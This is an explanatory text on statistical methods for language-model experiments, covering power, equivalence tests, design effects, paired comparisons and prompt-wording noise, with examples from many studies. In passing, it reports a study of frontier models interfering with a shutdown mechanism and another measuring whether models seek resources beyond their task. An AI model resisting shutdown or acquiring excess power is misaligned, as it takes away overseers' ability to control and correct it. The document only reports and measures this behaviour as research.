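When power is low, significant results also tend to overstate the true gap, an effect statisticians call exaggeration, or the winner's curse. With 100 trials per cell and rates around 70%, only observed gaps above about 12 points are significant. If the true gap is 3 points, an experiment that measures it accurately will find no significant difference. A significant gap in the right direction appears only when chance adds at least 9 points, so every such result overstates the true gap at least fourfold.

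The next table shows what can be detected with cells of 100 when the first group's true rate is 69% and the second group's is higher. The figures come from the normal approximation.

| True gap, in points | Power | Average size of the significant gaps, in points | Overstatement | Trials per cell for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 15 | 7.7 times | 8,200 |
| 3 | 8% | 15 | 5.1 times | 3,600 |
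| 7 | 20% | 16 | 2.3 times | 635 |
| 10 | 36% | 16 | 1.6 times | 300 |
| 15 | 71% | 18 | 1.2 times | 120 |

With cells of this size, significant gaps average 15 to 18 points whether the true gap is 2 points or 15, so a reader can infer very little about the size of the true gap from a significant 16-point gap alone. The direction can also be wrong. This happens in about one in ten significant results when the true gap is 3 points, and in nearly one in five when it is 2 points.

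This happens even without dishonesty if researchers write up only their significant results, or if readers remember only those. Larger cells remedy the problem, because a study with high power finds most true gaps significant, including the ones it underestimates.

The 7-point gap in the example is not significant at 100 trials per cell, so it was not selected for being significant. But picking the highest and lowest of several groups also favours gaps that chance has widened, so a follow-up experiment sized to detect exactly 7 points may be too small to detect the true difference.

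### Why a non-significant gap does not show equality

With 100 trials per cell, comparing 69% with 71% gives a p-value of 0.76. This is weak evidence that the two groups behave alike, because a study that small would miss a true gap of 10 points nearly two times in three.

Researchers need an equivalence test to show that two rates are about the same. Before seeing the data, they should choose a margin, the largest difference they would still consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one against a true difference at or above the upper margin and one against a true difference at or below the lower margin. If both p-values are below 0.05, the researchers can claim equivalence within the margin, and they should report the larger p-value. They can get the same result by checking whether a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within the margins. The interval is 90% rather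 than 95% because each test uses a 5% threshold, which leaves 5% outside the interval on each side.

Cells of 100 trials are too small to show that two acceptance rates near 70% are equivalent to within 10 points. The 90% interval for the difference extends about 10.7 points in each direction, so even two groups with identical observed rates would fail the test. With a margin of 5 points and no true difference, 80% power requires about 1,440 trials per cell.

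Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *XDecideBench*, applied such a test to language models that return a probability for each answer an application offers. Three of these models are fine-tuned versions of general-purpose models and make fewer errors than the originals. Šuppa and Kopčan asked whether fine-tuning removed the same share of errors in four languages with little text on the web (Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu) as in six with far more. They set a margin of 8 percentage points before running any model on the test data.

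Whether the results showed equivalence depended on how the original models' answer probabilities were obtained. In the main analysis, the models were run locally and the full text of each answer was scored. The share of errors removed was 3.4 points lower in the languages with less text, with a 90% interval from −7.3 to +0.6. This interval lies within the equivalence margin, and the test showed equivalence (p = 0.025). In a second, exploratory analysis, the probabilities of lettered options were read from a hosted service. The share was 3.9 points lower, with an interval from −8.4 to +0.6, and the test did not show equivalence (p = 0.066).

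The two estimates are half a point apart, so they don't support the conclusion that the languages were equal in one analysis and different in the other. The interval from the hosted service includes zero but also extends slightly past −8, so those data could not rule out a difference just larger than the margin.

Equivalence tests can also lack power. Šuppa and Kopčan calculated beforehand that theirs had a 70% chance of showing equivalence if the true difference was zero. A margin of 8.7 points would have raised this to 80%, and a margin of 5 points would have reduced it to almost zero. For each model alone, the power was only 23% to 35%, so they based the formal test on all three together. The main interval reaches −7.3 points, so the result does not rule out a difference of 5 points, which some readers may consider important.

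The same study also has a result that is statistically significant but small. On the development data, one model, Clef, removed a share of errors that was 3.2 points smaller in the languages with less text. The 95% interval, from −6.1 to −0.3, excludes zero, so the difference is unlikely to be chance alone. The interval also lies well within the margin Šuppa and Kopčan chose, 8 points either way, so by that margin the difference is unimportant.

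### The dispute over the 0.05 threshold

With 100 trials per cell, a group at 82% would differ significantly from the 69% group (p = 0.03), but a group at 80% would not (p = 0.07). Sorting results by significance would put the 82% and 80% groups in different categories, though they are only two points apart and nothing suggests that they differ from each other.

McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, object to reading significant results as proof of an effect and non-significant ones as proof that there is none, a habit they call "dichotomania". Earlier studies by McShane and Gal had found it in researchers from many fields and, to a lesser degree, in statisticians. The 2025 study tested thirteen language models released between 2023 and early 2025, with 100 trials per cell.

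In one of the questions, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and the model had to choose the most accurate statement about a new patient's chances. When the prompt gave a p-value of 0.049, ChatGPT 4o answered in all 100 trials that the patient was more likely to recover on drug A. When the p-value was 0.051, it gave that answer in 31 trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 Mini went from 100 trials to 0. McShane and colleagues also added the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values, one of which warns against conclusions based only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. With these included, ChatGPT 4o's count at 0.051 fell from 31 to 3.

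Cells of 100 were more than large enough to detect differences of this size. Not every model showed the habit, since Claude 3 Haiku chose drug A every time at both p-values until the researchers added the principles. These models are now old, so the results are poor evidence about current ones.

McShane and colleagues count drug A as the correct answer at every p-value. That is debatable, since a cautious reader might say the data can't settle the matter. But that reader should say so at both p = 0.049 and p = 0.051. With a flat prior, the probability that drug A is better is 97.55% in the first case and 97.45% in the second, a difference too small to justify changing the answer.

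The argument for keeping a significance threshold is that without one, researchers who have spent weeks on an experiment can describe almost any gap as suggestive. Setting a threshold in advance takes away some of that freedom. It also limits false claims when there is no true difference, to about one time in twenty for a single planned comparison with a threshold of 0.05. Many decisions are also between two options, such as whether a developer adopts a new wording for an offer or keeps the old one, and require some rule for choosing. The 1.96 in the sample-size formula already reflects a 0.05 threshold, although researchers can also choose a sample size that gives an interval of a certain width.

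*XDecideBench* shows both why a fixed threshold can seem arbitrary and why it is useful. Šuppa and Kopčan tested two hypotheses and corrected for this with Holm's method, which compares the smaller p-value with 0.025 and, if it passes, the larger one with 0.05. The other hypothesis had a p-value of 0.0001, so the equivalence result of 0.0252 had to meet only the 0.05 threshold. It would have missed the stricter threshold by 0.0002. It is hard to believe that so small a difference separates evidence for equivalence from a lack of it. But the researchers fixed the rule before they had the data, so readers don't have to wonder whether they chose the more convenient threshold afterwards.

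A fixed threshold makes most sense when researchers have committed to a comparison, a cell size and a decision in advance. It offers much less protection when someone notices a gap in finished results, because they chose what to test after seeing the data.

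## Repeated samples, shared items and paired comparisons

Every calculation so far has treated 100 trials as 100 independent pieces of evidence. In experiments with language models, trials often aren't independent. Sampling another response to an old scenario takes much less effort than writing a new one, so researchers tend to fill a cell by running a few items many times. The extra responses add less information than the cell size suggests. Researchers also tend to give every model the same items, and comparing the models item by item can be much more precise than the formulas for independent cells imply.

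### The design effect

Suppose a researcher writes ten scenarios, each containing an offer, and samples the model's response to each one ten times. The model nearly always accepts the attractive offers and mostly declines the suspicious ones, so after a few responses to a scenario, the rest are partly predictable. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this predictability as the correlation between two responses to the same scenario. It equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenarios. It ranges from 0, when every scenario has the same acceptance rate, to 1, when the model always gives the same answer to a given scenario and responses after the first add no information.

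With k items and m trials per item, the variance of the acceptance rate has two parts. Differences between items contribute ρp(1 − p)/k, and randomness within items contributes (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/(km). Writing n for the cell size km, the two parts add up to

variance = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first bracket is the variance for independent trials. The second is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the cell size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. For ten items sampled ten times each with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 trials are as informative as about 27 independent ones.

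| How 100 trials are divided | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, once each | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 items, twice each | 91 | 77 | 67 |
| 20 items, 5 times each | 71 | 45 | 33 |
| 10 items, 10 times each | 53 | 27 | 18 |
| 5 items, 20 times each | 34 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 item, 100 times | 9 | 3 | 2 |

A ρ of 0.3 is not extreme. At an overall rate of 69%, it means that acceptance rates vary across items with a standard deviation of about 25 points. With ten items, the standard error of the 69% rises from 4.6 to 8.9 points, and the interval widens from 60–78% to about 52–86%. If each group had its own ten items, the interval for the 7-point gap would run from about −17 to +31 points.

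These figures apply to a claim about the wider class of scenarios that the ten represent. For a claim about only those ten, the differences between them don't count as error, and the standard error falls to 3.9 points. The textbook figure of 4.6 is therefore wrong for both claims. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, explains that repeated responses to one prompt may be independent draws from the model's distribution of responses to that prompt, but they aren't independent in the way that answers from different people are.

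*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) calculates every statistic within each prompt before combining prompts. For one of its measurements, treating each row of data as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called this kind of mistake pseudoreplication. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning sample sizes around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, instead of the number of responses.

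### Miller's split of the variance

Miller starts from the idea that the questions in an evaluation are a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The quantity to estimate is the model's average score over that whole population, μ. The score on question i is

s_i = x_i + ε_i.

Here x_i is the average score the model would get over unlimited attempts at question i, and ε_i is the random deviation on one attempt. In an acceptance experiment, x_i is the model's acceptance rate for one item. With n independent items and one response to each, the variance of the estimate is

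Var(μ̂) = [Var(x) + E(σ_i²)]/n,

where σ_i² is the variance of ε_i. Var(x) is the between-item part, E(σ_i²) is the average within-item part, and ρ is the first as a share of the total.

Resampling reduces only the within-item part of the variance. If the model answers every item K times and the researcher averages the answers, that part falls to E(σ_i²)/K while Var(x) stays the same. Miller gives an example in which the items' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ_i²) is 1/6. Two responses per item then cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, and the reduction can never exceed two thirds.

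In that case ρ is 1/3, and Miller's formula agrees exactly with the design effect. The limit also applies to the ten scenarios with ρ = 0.3. Sampling each of them 100 times instead of ten raises the effective sample size only from 27 to 33. Spreading the same 1,000 responses over 100 scenarios would raise it to 270.

Researchers who sample several responses per item should average the responses to each item, then calculate the standard error from those averages. Pooling all the responses as if each were a new item repeats the mistake described above. A design with one response per item avoids this mistake but can't separate the two parts of the variance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that such designs can mistake random variation between responses for an effect of the prompt.

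If a model must answer with a single word and without reasoning first, a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can remove the within-item part altogether by recording the probability of "yes" instead of sampling an answer. Miller recommends this where possible.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, just to reduce noise. Suppose a model's acceptance rates for different items are spread evenly between one third and 100%, for an overall rate of 67%. At temperature zero, the model would always accept the items it had accepted more than half the time and never accept the others. The variance between items would rise about fivefold, and the overall rate would rise by 8 points to 75%, a larger change than the gap between 69% and 76%.

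Miller gave no measurements of how large the two parts usually are, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured them for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the within-item part was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and the between-item part was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This supports Miller's warning about temperature. But all of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so typical values for offers and requests could be quite different.

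In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) also counted variation from the choice of judge model and the phrasing of prompts, which the two-part split leaves out. Ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

### Items that come in groups

Items can themselves be related, as when several questions concern the same passage of text. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

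SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄)].

SE is the ordinary standard error, c stands for a cluster of related items, and i and j are two different items in it. If items in the same cluster tend to score above or below the average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The formula estimates the dependence from the data, so nobody has to choose a value of ρ.

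Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models on three tests. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, whose 2,500 questions are 250 mathematics problems in several languages. That ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28, close to the 0.3 in the example. Such values therefore do occur, although translated mathematics problems are not repeated offers.

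The cluster bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. It works like the ordinary bootstrap but resamples whole items instead of single trials. It draws 60 items at random with replacement from a dataset of 60, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and it keeps all the trials of each item drawn. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this method for repeated answers to the same question and for questions about the same passage.

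Both methods need a fair number of clusters. *GYROval* cites a guideline of about 50 from the econometricians Cameron and Miller (a different Miller), because clustered standard errors tend to be too small below that. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem with Miller's clustered formula on small simulated datasets. For clustered questions, they prefer a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate. With ten scenarios, any method gives little information about how an eleventh would turn out.

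Researchers also have to decide what counts as a cluster. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* examined whether MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, was large enough to detect the observed gap between each of nine pairs of neighbouring models with 80% power. The test was too small for four pairs if the questions were treated as independent, and for six if questions in the same subject were treated as a cluster. For one pair, 6.6 points apart, clustering raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036 for that pair, but with about 859 questions per subject, the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the number of questions needed, was 31.5.

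That correction makes sense if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range of subjects. If they are the only subjects of interest, the variation between them isn't sampling error, and the correction is too severe. The result also depends on how the questions are grouped. Five pairs were out of reach when each subject was split in half, and nine were when questions were grouped by difficulty. A researcher testing offers faces the same choice when several scenarios share a template, a sum of money or a character.

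### Comparing two models on the same items

Differences between items do much less harm when both models face the same ones. If the sample happens to contain unusually attractive offers, both acceptance rates rise, and the gap between them changes little. For models A and B, Miller takes the difference on each item, d_i = s_{A,i} − s_{B,i}, and calculates the standard error from the differences:

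SE_paired = √[Σ(d_i − d̄)²/(n(n − 1))].

Pairing the two models' scores on the same n items reduces the variance of the gap by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n. The covariance is positive when the models tend to accept the same items. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation r, pairing cuts the variance of the gap by the fraction r.

Miller's own example understates the benefit of pairing. For two models with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5, he says pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. His formula gives 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, a reduction of half. Because of this error, he also overestimates the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference, giving about 969 when about 727 would be enough.

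Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on popular tests. If two models' answers to offers had a correlation of 0.5, detecting true rates of 69% and 76% with 80% power would take about 320 shared items instead of 635 independent trials per cell. *Resolution Diagnostics* found a similar saving in 40 real comparisons, where the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. That paper attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula includes the covariance and assumes a paired analysis.

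Resampling helps more in a paired comparison than for a single rate. Pairing removes the item differences that both models share, so most of what remains is often randomness in repeated answers to the same item, which averaging can reduce. In Wang's HumanEval example, for models near 50% accuracy, either pairing or averaging many answers alone lowers the smallest significant difference from about 11 points to 8. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

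Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published percentages. On many tests, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. For 100 shared items and a rate of 69%, the rule would give a standard error of 4.6 points instead of 6.3, and the 7-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.13. It is unknown whether acceptance decisions follow this rule.

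*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends repeated-measures analysis of variance for comparing more than two models. This tests whether any of the models differ, while accounting for the shared items. With two models, it gives the same result as Miller's paired test. In the example, it would test whether the four groups at 69%, 71%, 74% and 76% differ at all before anyone compares a particular pair.

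### McNemar's test

When each model gives one yes-or-no response per item, the standard paired test is McNemar's test (1947). It uses only the items on which the two models disagree. If neither model is more likely to accept overall, each disagreement is equally likely to have either model as the one that accepted. The exact version of the test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

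Suppose the 69% and 76% groups are two models that answered the same 100 items once each. They might both accept 68 items and both decline 23. The 76% model alone accepts eight of the other nine, and the 69% model alone accepts one. If either model were equally likely to be the one that accepts when they disagree, these nine items would be like nine fair coin tosses. The probability of one or fewer heads in nine tosses is (1 + 9)/512, and doubling it to cover both directions gives a p-value of 0.04.

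The same two percentages can also come from 17 disagreements, split 12 to 5. In that case, both models accept 64 items and both decline 19, and the p-value is 0.14. The table adds a third case with 41 disagreements, about as many as two models with unrelated answers would have. The intervals use the normal approximation.

| Disagreements in 100 items | Split | Interval for the 7-point gap, in points | Exact p-value |
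|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 to 1 | +1.3 to +12.7 | 0.04 |
| 17 | 12 to 5 | −1.0 to +15.0 | 0.14 |
| 41 | 24 to 17 | −5.5 to +19.5 | 0.35 |

A reader who sees only 69% and 76% can't tell which row applies. The last row is hardly better than the unpaired comparison, because pairing doesn't reduce the uncertainty when the models have no tendency to accept the same items.

The p-value also doesn't depend on how many items the models agree on. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with the same 8 to 1 split, but among 20 items. The p-value is again 0.04, although the gap is 35 points instead of 7. A report of McNemar's test should therefore also give the gap and the number of items. *FutureBench* (2026), which compares how often models adopt a false answer under different prompts, lists the disagreements in each direction for its 902 shared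 items, so readers can calculate both the gap and the p-value.

The first row of the table is less likely than it looks if the models' answers vary randomly between runs. With ρ = 0.3 and an acceptance rate of 69%, a model run twice would disagree with itself on about 30 of 100 items, so two different models would be unlikely to disagree on only nine. That would require a ρ of roughly 0.8, meaning that the models nearly always gave the same answer to the same item. A more typical split for ρ = 0.3 would be 18 to 11, with a p-value of about 0.26. Averaging several responses per item would reduce this noise, but the researcher would then have to replace McNemar's test with the paired standard error or a bootstrap over items.

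McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies it to 635 rules from a smaller number of scenarios. Its bootstrap over scenarios gives margins of 15 to 25 points on single scores, and the paper rightly concludes that readers should look at paired comparisons instead of overlapping intervals. But pairing doesn't make rules from the same scenario independent. The largest gain, 24.3 points for GPT-5.3-chat, would probably survive a correction for this, but the p-values for smaller gains are harder to trust.

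### Repeated questions and pairing in one experiment

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) combined these methods to test whether further training makes models behave worse. One set of 180 prompts, made up of 30 questions in six paraphrases each, measures whether a model declines opportunities to gain more resources or influence than its task needs. Every version of a model answered each prompt twice, and Kaplan compared versions prompt by prompt. Because paraphrases of a question tend to get similar answers, the bootstrap resampled whole questions.

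The two rounds of answers also served as a null test, a comparison in which the true difference is zero. Across 40 model versions, the two rounds typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero for two of them, the number expected by chance. Because both rounds used the same questions, the 3 points reflect only randomness in the answers and scoring.

Llama 3.1 8B gave the desired answer about 63% of the time, which is fairly close to the rates in the example. In two comparisons with that model, the smallest changes Kaplan could detect with 80% power were 8.3 and 10.8 points. With two cells of 360 independent responses each, the smallest detectable change would be about 10 points. Pairing therefore seems to have gained roughly as much information as repeating questions lost. Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point change would take up to 140 questions for models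 whose answers vary this much.

### Code review with only the author's name changed

A 2026 experiment on code review shows how precise a paired design can be and how much a narrow interval can leave out. It tested whether language models judge code by the reputation of the AI model that supposedly wrote it. The reviewing model saw a short Python program and chose whether to merge it or test it first. In the main version, testing took three minutes and merging a bug meant losing two hours. The code was the same in every condition, and only the claimed author's name changed.

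The dataset had 100 items, each with a correct version and a version containing one bug. Every estimate uses the 63 items that were checked, ten by the experimenter by hand and 53 by an AI agent. The reviewers were Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, all with reasoning switched off. The experimenter recorded the probability each reviewer gave to merging instead of sampling answers, which removed the within-item randomness, as Miller recommends. For each item, the analysis averaged the merge probabilities of the correct and buggy versions, then took the difference between two author names. It bootstrapped these differences over the 63 items.

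Three invented names provided a noise floor. They had no reputation, so any effect must have come from something else, such as the mere presence of a name. The effects on Qwen's probability of merging with English prompts were as follows.

| Comparison | Change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name v no name | +7.7 | +6.5 to +8.9 |
| Other AI models Qwen recognised v no name | +10.0 | +8.7 to +11.2 |
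| Claude Opus 4.6 v no name | +18.9 | +17.1 to +20.8 |
| Qwen's own family v other recognised models | −5.6 | −6.2 to −4.9 |
| American v Chinese models | +2.7 | +2.3 to +3.1 |

Invented names produce most of the 10-point increase seen for recognised models, which leaves only about 2 points for being recognised. Without the invented names, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of reputation. Claude Opus 4.6 is about 11 points above the invented names, so the reviewer does seem to respond to that particular name.

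The intervals are narrow for 63 items. The standard error of the 7.7-point effect is about 0.6 points. If the experimenter had sampled one yes-or-no answer per item and used different items for each condition, the standard error would have been about 6.6 points. It is smaller because the experimenter used the same code in each condition and measured probabilities instead of sampling answers.

The results differed for the other reviewers. Every family of names made gpt-oss less likely to merge, with OpenAI's names having the smallest effect and Gemma's the largest. Gemma names changed 34 of gpt-oss's 126 decisions from merging to testing. Yet "an external assistant", which carries no reputation, lowered its probability of merging more than any other single label, by 20 points.

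For Gemma, American names scored 2.2 points lower than Chinese ones, with an interval from −4.4 to −0.5. The interval excludes zero, but the experimenter treated the difference as noise because the invented names differed from one another by similar amounts. This was sensible because the bootstrap measures only how much an effect would change with other items of the same kind, while the invented names show how much it changes with an arbitrary choice of name.

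The experimenter found no consistent preference for models from the reviewer's own country, or for models with open or closed weights. Qwen showed a clear 2.7-point preference for American names, but it preferred Chinese names when the prompt was in Polish or Chinese.

The experimenter lists several limits. The study used three open-weight reviewers without reasoning, and no closed ones. The dataset was small, came from a single generating model and had only limited human checking. Polish was the only control language and not an ideal one. The effects ranged from 3 to 19 points. The reviewers' training data was also too old to include model names from 2025 or 2026, so Qwen may have been responding to the name "Claude" rather than to that particular version.

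The items may also be less independent than the bootstrap assumes. The full dataset covered 33 types of bug in seven subject areas, so some of the 63 items probably share a type. If names matter more for some types of bug than for others, the intervals are too narrow.

### Forty thousand proposals from 776 groups

Very large samples can have the same problem. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had people bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could reach a deal and leave out the third. All 2,234 participants were human, but some were labelled as AI on the other players' screens. Each group played ten rounds with the same members and labels.

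Players labelled Human succeeded with 3,913 of 18,905 proposals (20.7%), and players labelled AI with 4,081 of 20,821 (19.6%). These nearly 40,000 proposals came from 776 groups, about 51 per group, and the members of a group kept responding to one another, so the proposals cannot be assumed to be independent. Treating them as independent would give the gap of 1.1 points an interval of about 0.3 to 1.9 points and a p-value below 0.01. If the two rates came from separate groups, a ρ of only 0.02 would make the gap non-significant. Godazgar and colleagues therefore calculated their standard errors by group and resampled whole groups for the averages in their main charts.

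The direction of the gap also depends on the type of group.

| Group | Success of players labelled Human | Success of players labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelled Human, one AI | 22.6% | 20.0% |
| One labelled Human, two AI | 16.4% | 21.3% |
| All groups, including those with a single label | 20.7% | 19.6% |

In both kinds of mixed group, the players with the majority label did better. The overall gap of 1.1 points averages these opposite results, and a different mix of groups could have reversed it. Counting by proposal also gives more weight to groups that bargained longer. A round ends with one agreement at most, so a group that makes many proposals will tend to have a low success rate whatever its labels. Godazgar and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory and say it can't separate the effect of the label from the content of the offers or the opportunities to form a coalition.

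Godazgar and colleagues' main result is much stronger. In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled Human. The estimated difference was £0.150, with an interval of £0.112 to £0.188 after clustering by group. They had predicted this result before collecting the data, and it had the same direction in both kinds of mixed group. The difference was £0.223 where most players had the Human label and £0.117 where most had the AI label.

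## Noise that more samples do not remove

More trials, more items and paired comparisons reduce random error, which differs from one trial or item to the next and averages out. Errors that affect every trial in a cell in the same way don't average out. If one wording of an offer makes a model accept 5 percentage points more often than an equally reasonable wording would, the extra 5 points remain after 100,000 trials. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* names hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation besides random sampling, which is the only source the textbook interval covers.

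### How a larger sample can mislead

Messing estimated the size of one such error from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on command-line tasks. The data cover 17 models and six harnesses, the programs that give a model its system prompt and tools and run it in a loop. Any effect that a harness has on all models equally cancels out when two models use the same harness. But each harness also helped some models more than others, and these model-specific shifts had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The gap between two models under one harness contains two such shifts, which add an error with a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or 4.9 points.

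Acceptance rates may be more or less sensitive to the setup than scores on command-line tasks. If they are equally sensitive, the 7-point gap between 69% and 76% has the following margins of error.

| Trials per cell | 95% margin from sampling alone, in points | 95% margin including the setup, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±12.3 | ±15.7 |
| 1,000 | ±3.9 | ±10.5 |
| 10,000 | ±1.2 | ±9.8 |

The second margin never falls below 9.7 points, so no number of trials under a single setup would make a 7-point gap significant. Averaging over six setups would cut the extra error from 4.9 to 2.0 points.

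Messing also measured the effect on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Three judge models each scored the same matches with five versions of the judging prompt, and Messing used the average of all fifteen combinations as the target. With 100 matches, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage of that average. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals around the result of a single combination.

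As with items, whether a shift caused by wording counts as an error depends on the claim. A developer who will use one fixed prompt can ignore other wordings, but a claim that one model trusts offers less than another is about offers in general, so variation between wordings adds to its uncertainty.

### Wording and option order

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models in five classic social experiments, with 9,115 runs in total. In the repeated games, nearly every model had 30 runs of the standard version and ten of each version that changed one feature of the setup.

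The standard runs hardly varied. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, five models' cooperation rates rounded to 1.00 and one model's rounded to 0.00. Bin Tareaf reports that I², the share of the variation between models that sampling error doesn't explain, was 100% for four of the five main outcomes and 90.8% for the fifth. Bin Tareaf considers these values uninformative, since any difference between models pushes I² towards 100% when each model's results barely vary between runs. If two models averaged 69% and 71% over 30 runs each, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point between runs, the gap would be more than 15 standard errors.

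Yet minor changes to the prompt greatly changed some of these stable results. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 points, from 85% to about 27%, and Llama-3.1's by 40 points. In another experiment, groups of 24 agents had to agree on a name. Phi-3 groups succeeded in 90% of runs when the prompt described each agent in a sentence, and in none when it gave the same description as a table. Llama-3.1 groups never agreed in the standard version, but always did when the prompt told the agents to be self-interested.

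Presenting the same information to the agents differently had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing the information itself had one in 56 of 111. The models Bin Tareaf tested were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the size of these effects may not carry over to leading models.

The naming experiment also shows how a detail that nobody varies can support a wrong explanation. In the original runs, every agent saw the ten names in the same order. Six models agreed on a name after 50 interactions, the earliest point the scoring rule could detect, which looked like recall of a memorised convention rather than negotiation. More runs with the same order would only have made that explanation look more certain. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, five of the six models still agreed, but they needed 75 to 129 interactions.

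Newer commercial models are also sensitive to prompt format. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) changed only the format of the agents' personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The largest shift in cooperation was 7.7 points for deepseek-v3.2 and 77.7 points for claude-haiku-4-5. Because the shifts differ so much between models, comparing two models on the same prompt doesn't cancel the effect of its format.

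A model may also favour "yes" or "no" regardless of what is asked, and the order of the options can change how much. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models about moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, which included both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" versions of each question. A model that answers consistently says yes to one version and no to the other, so half of its answers should be yes. Huang's estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, said yes about 5% of the time when the prompt listed "yes" first and about 26% when it listed "no" first. That difference of about 21 points is three times the largest gap in the example.

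Alternating the order removes that effect but can miss a bias towards affirmative answers. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias towards the word "yes", but when Huang replaced yes and no with the letters A and B and balanced their order and meaning, the model gave the affirmative answer about 71% of the time. Consistent answers would give 50%. In an acceptance experiment, such a model could accept more offers because acceptance is the affirmative answer. Asking some questions in reverse, so that the affirmative answer means declining, would reveal this bias.

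Even very large experiments have this problem. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models to see how often they interfered with a shutdown mechanism. That is about 7,700 trials per model, which would be enough to estimate a rate near 70% to within about one percentage point if they were all run under one condition. The rates still changed with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown, and with whether it was in the system prompt or the user prompt. One reported rate is 97%, with an interval of 96% to 98%. That interval includes the variation from repeated sampling under those conditions, but not the effect of rewording or moving the instruction.

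Wording matters much less in some tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%, so some apparent effects of wording are scoring failures. But acceptance decisions have no answer key, and Greenblatt's objection rates ranged from 60% to 94% over sixteen wordings, which suggests that such decisions can be very sensitive to wording.

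### System prompts and sampling settings

Researchers don't always know the full prompt a model receives. Huang intercepted what command-line clients send to the model along with a researcher's question. By default, the Claude client added descriptions of 30 tools and a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering. Huang also compared data collected through such clients with data from direct requests. The share of replies that a program could read differed by 41 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning and by 0.2 points for GPT-5.5. The two datasets also came from different dates, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had data that could separate the effect of the client from change over time. For that model, most of the apparent effect of the client on one measure of order bias was a change over time.

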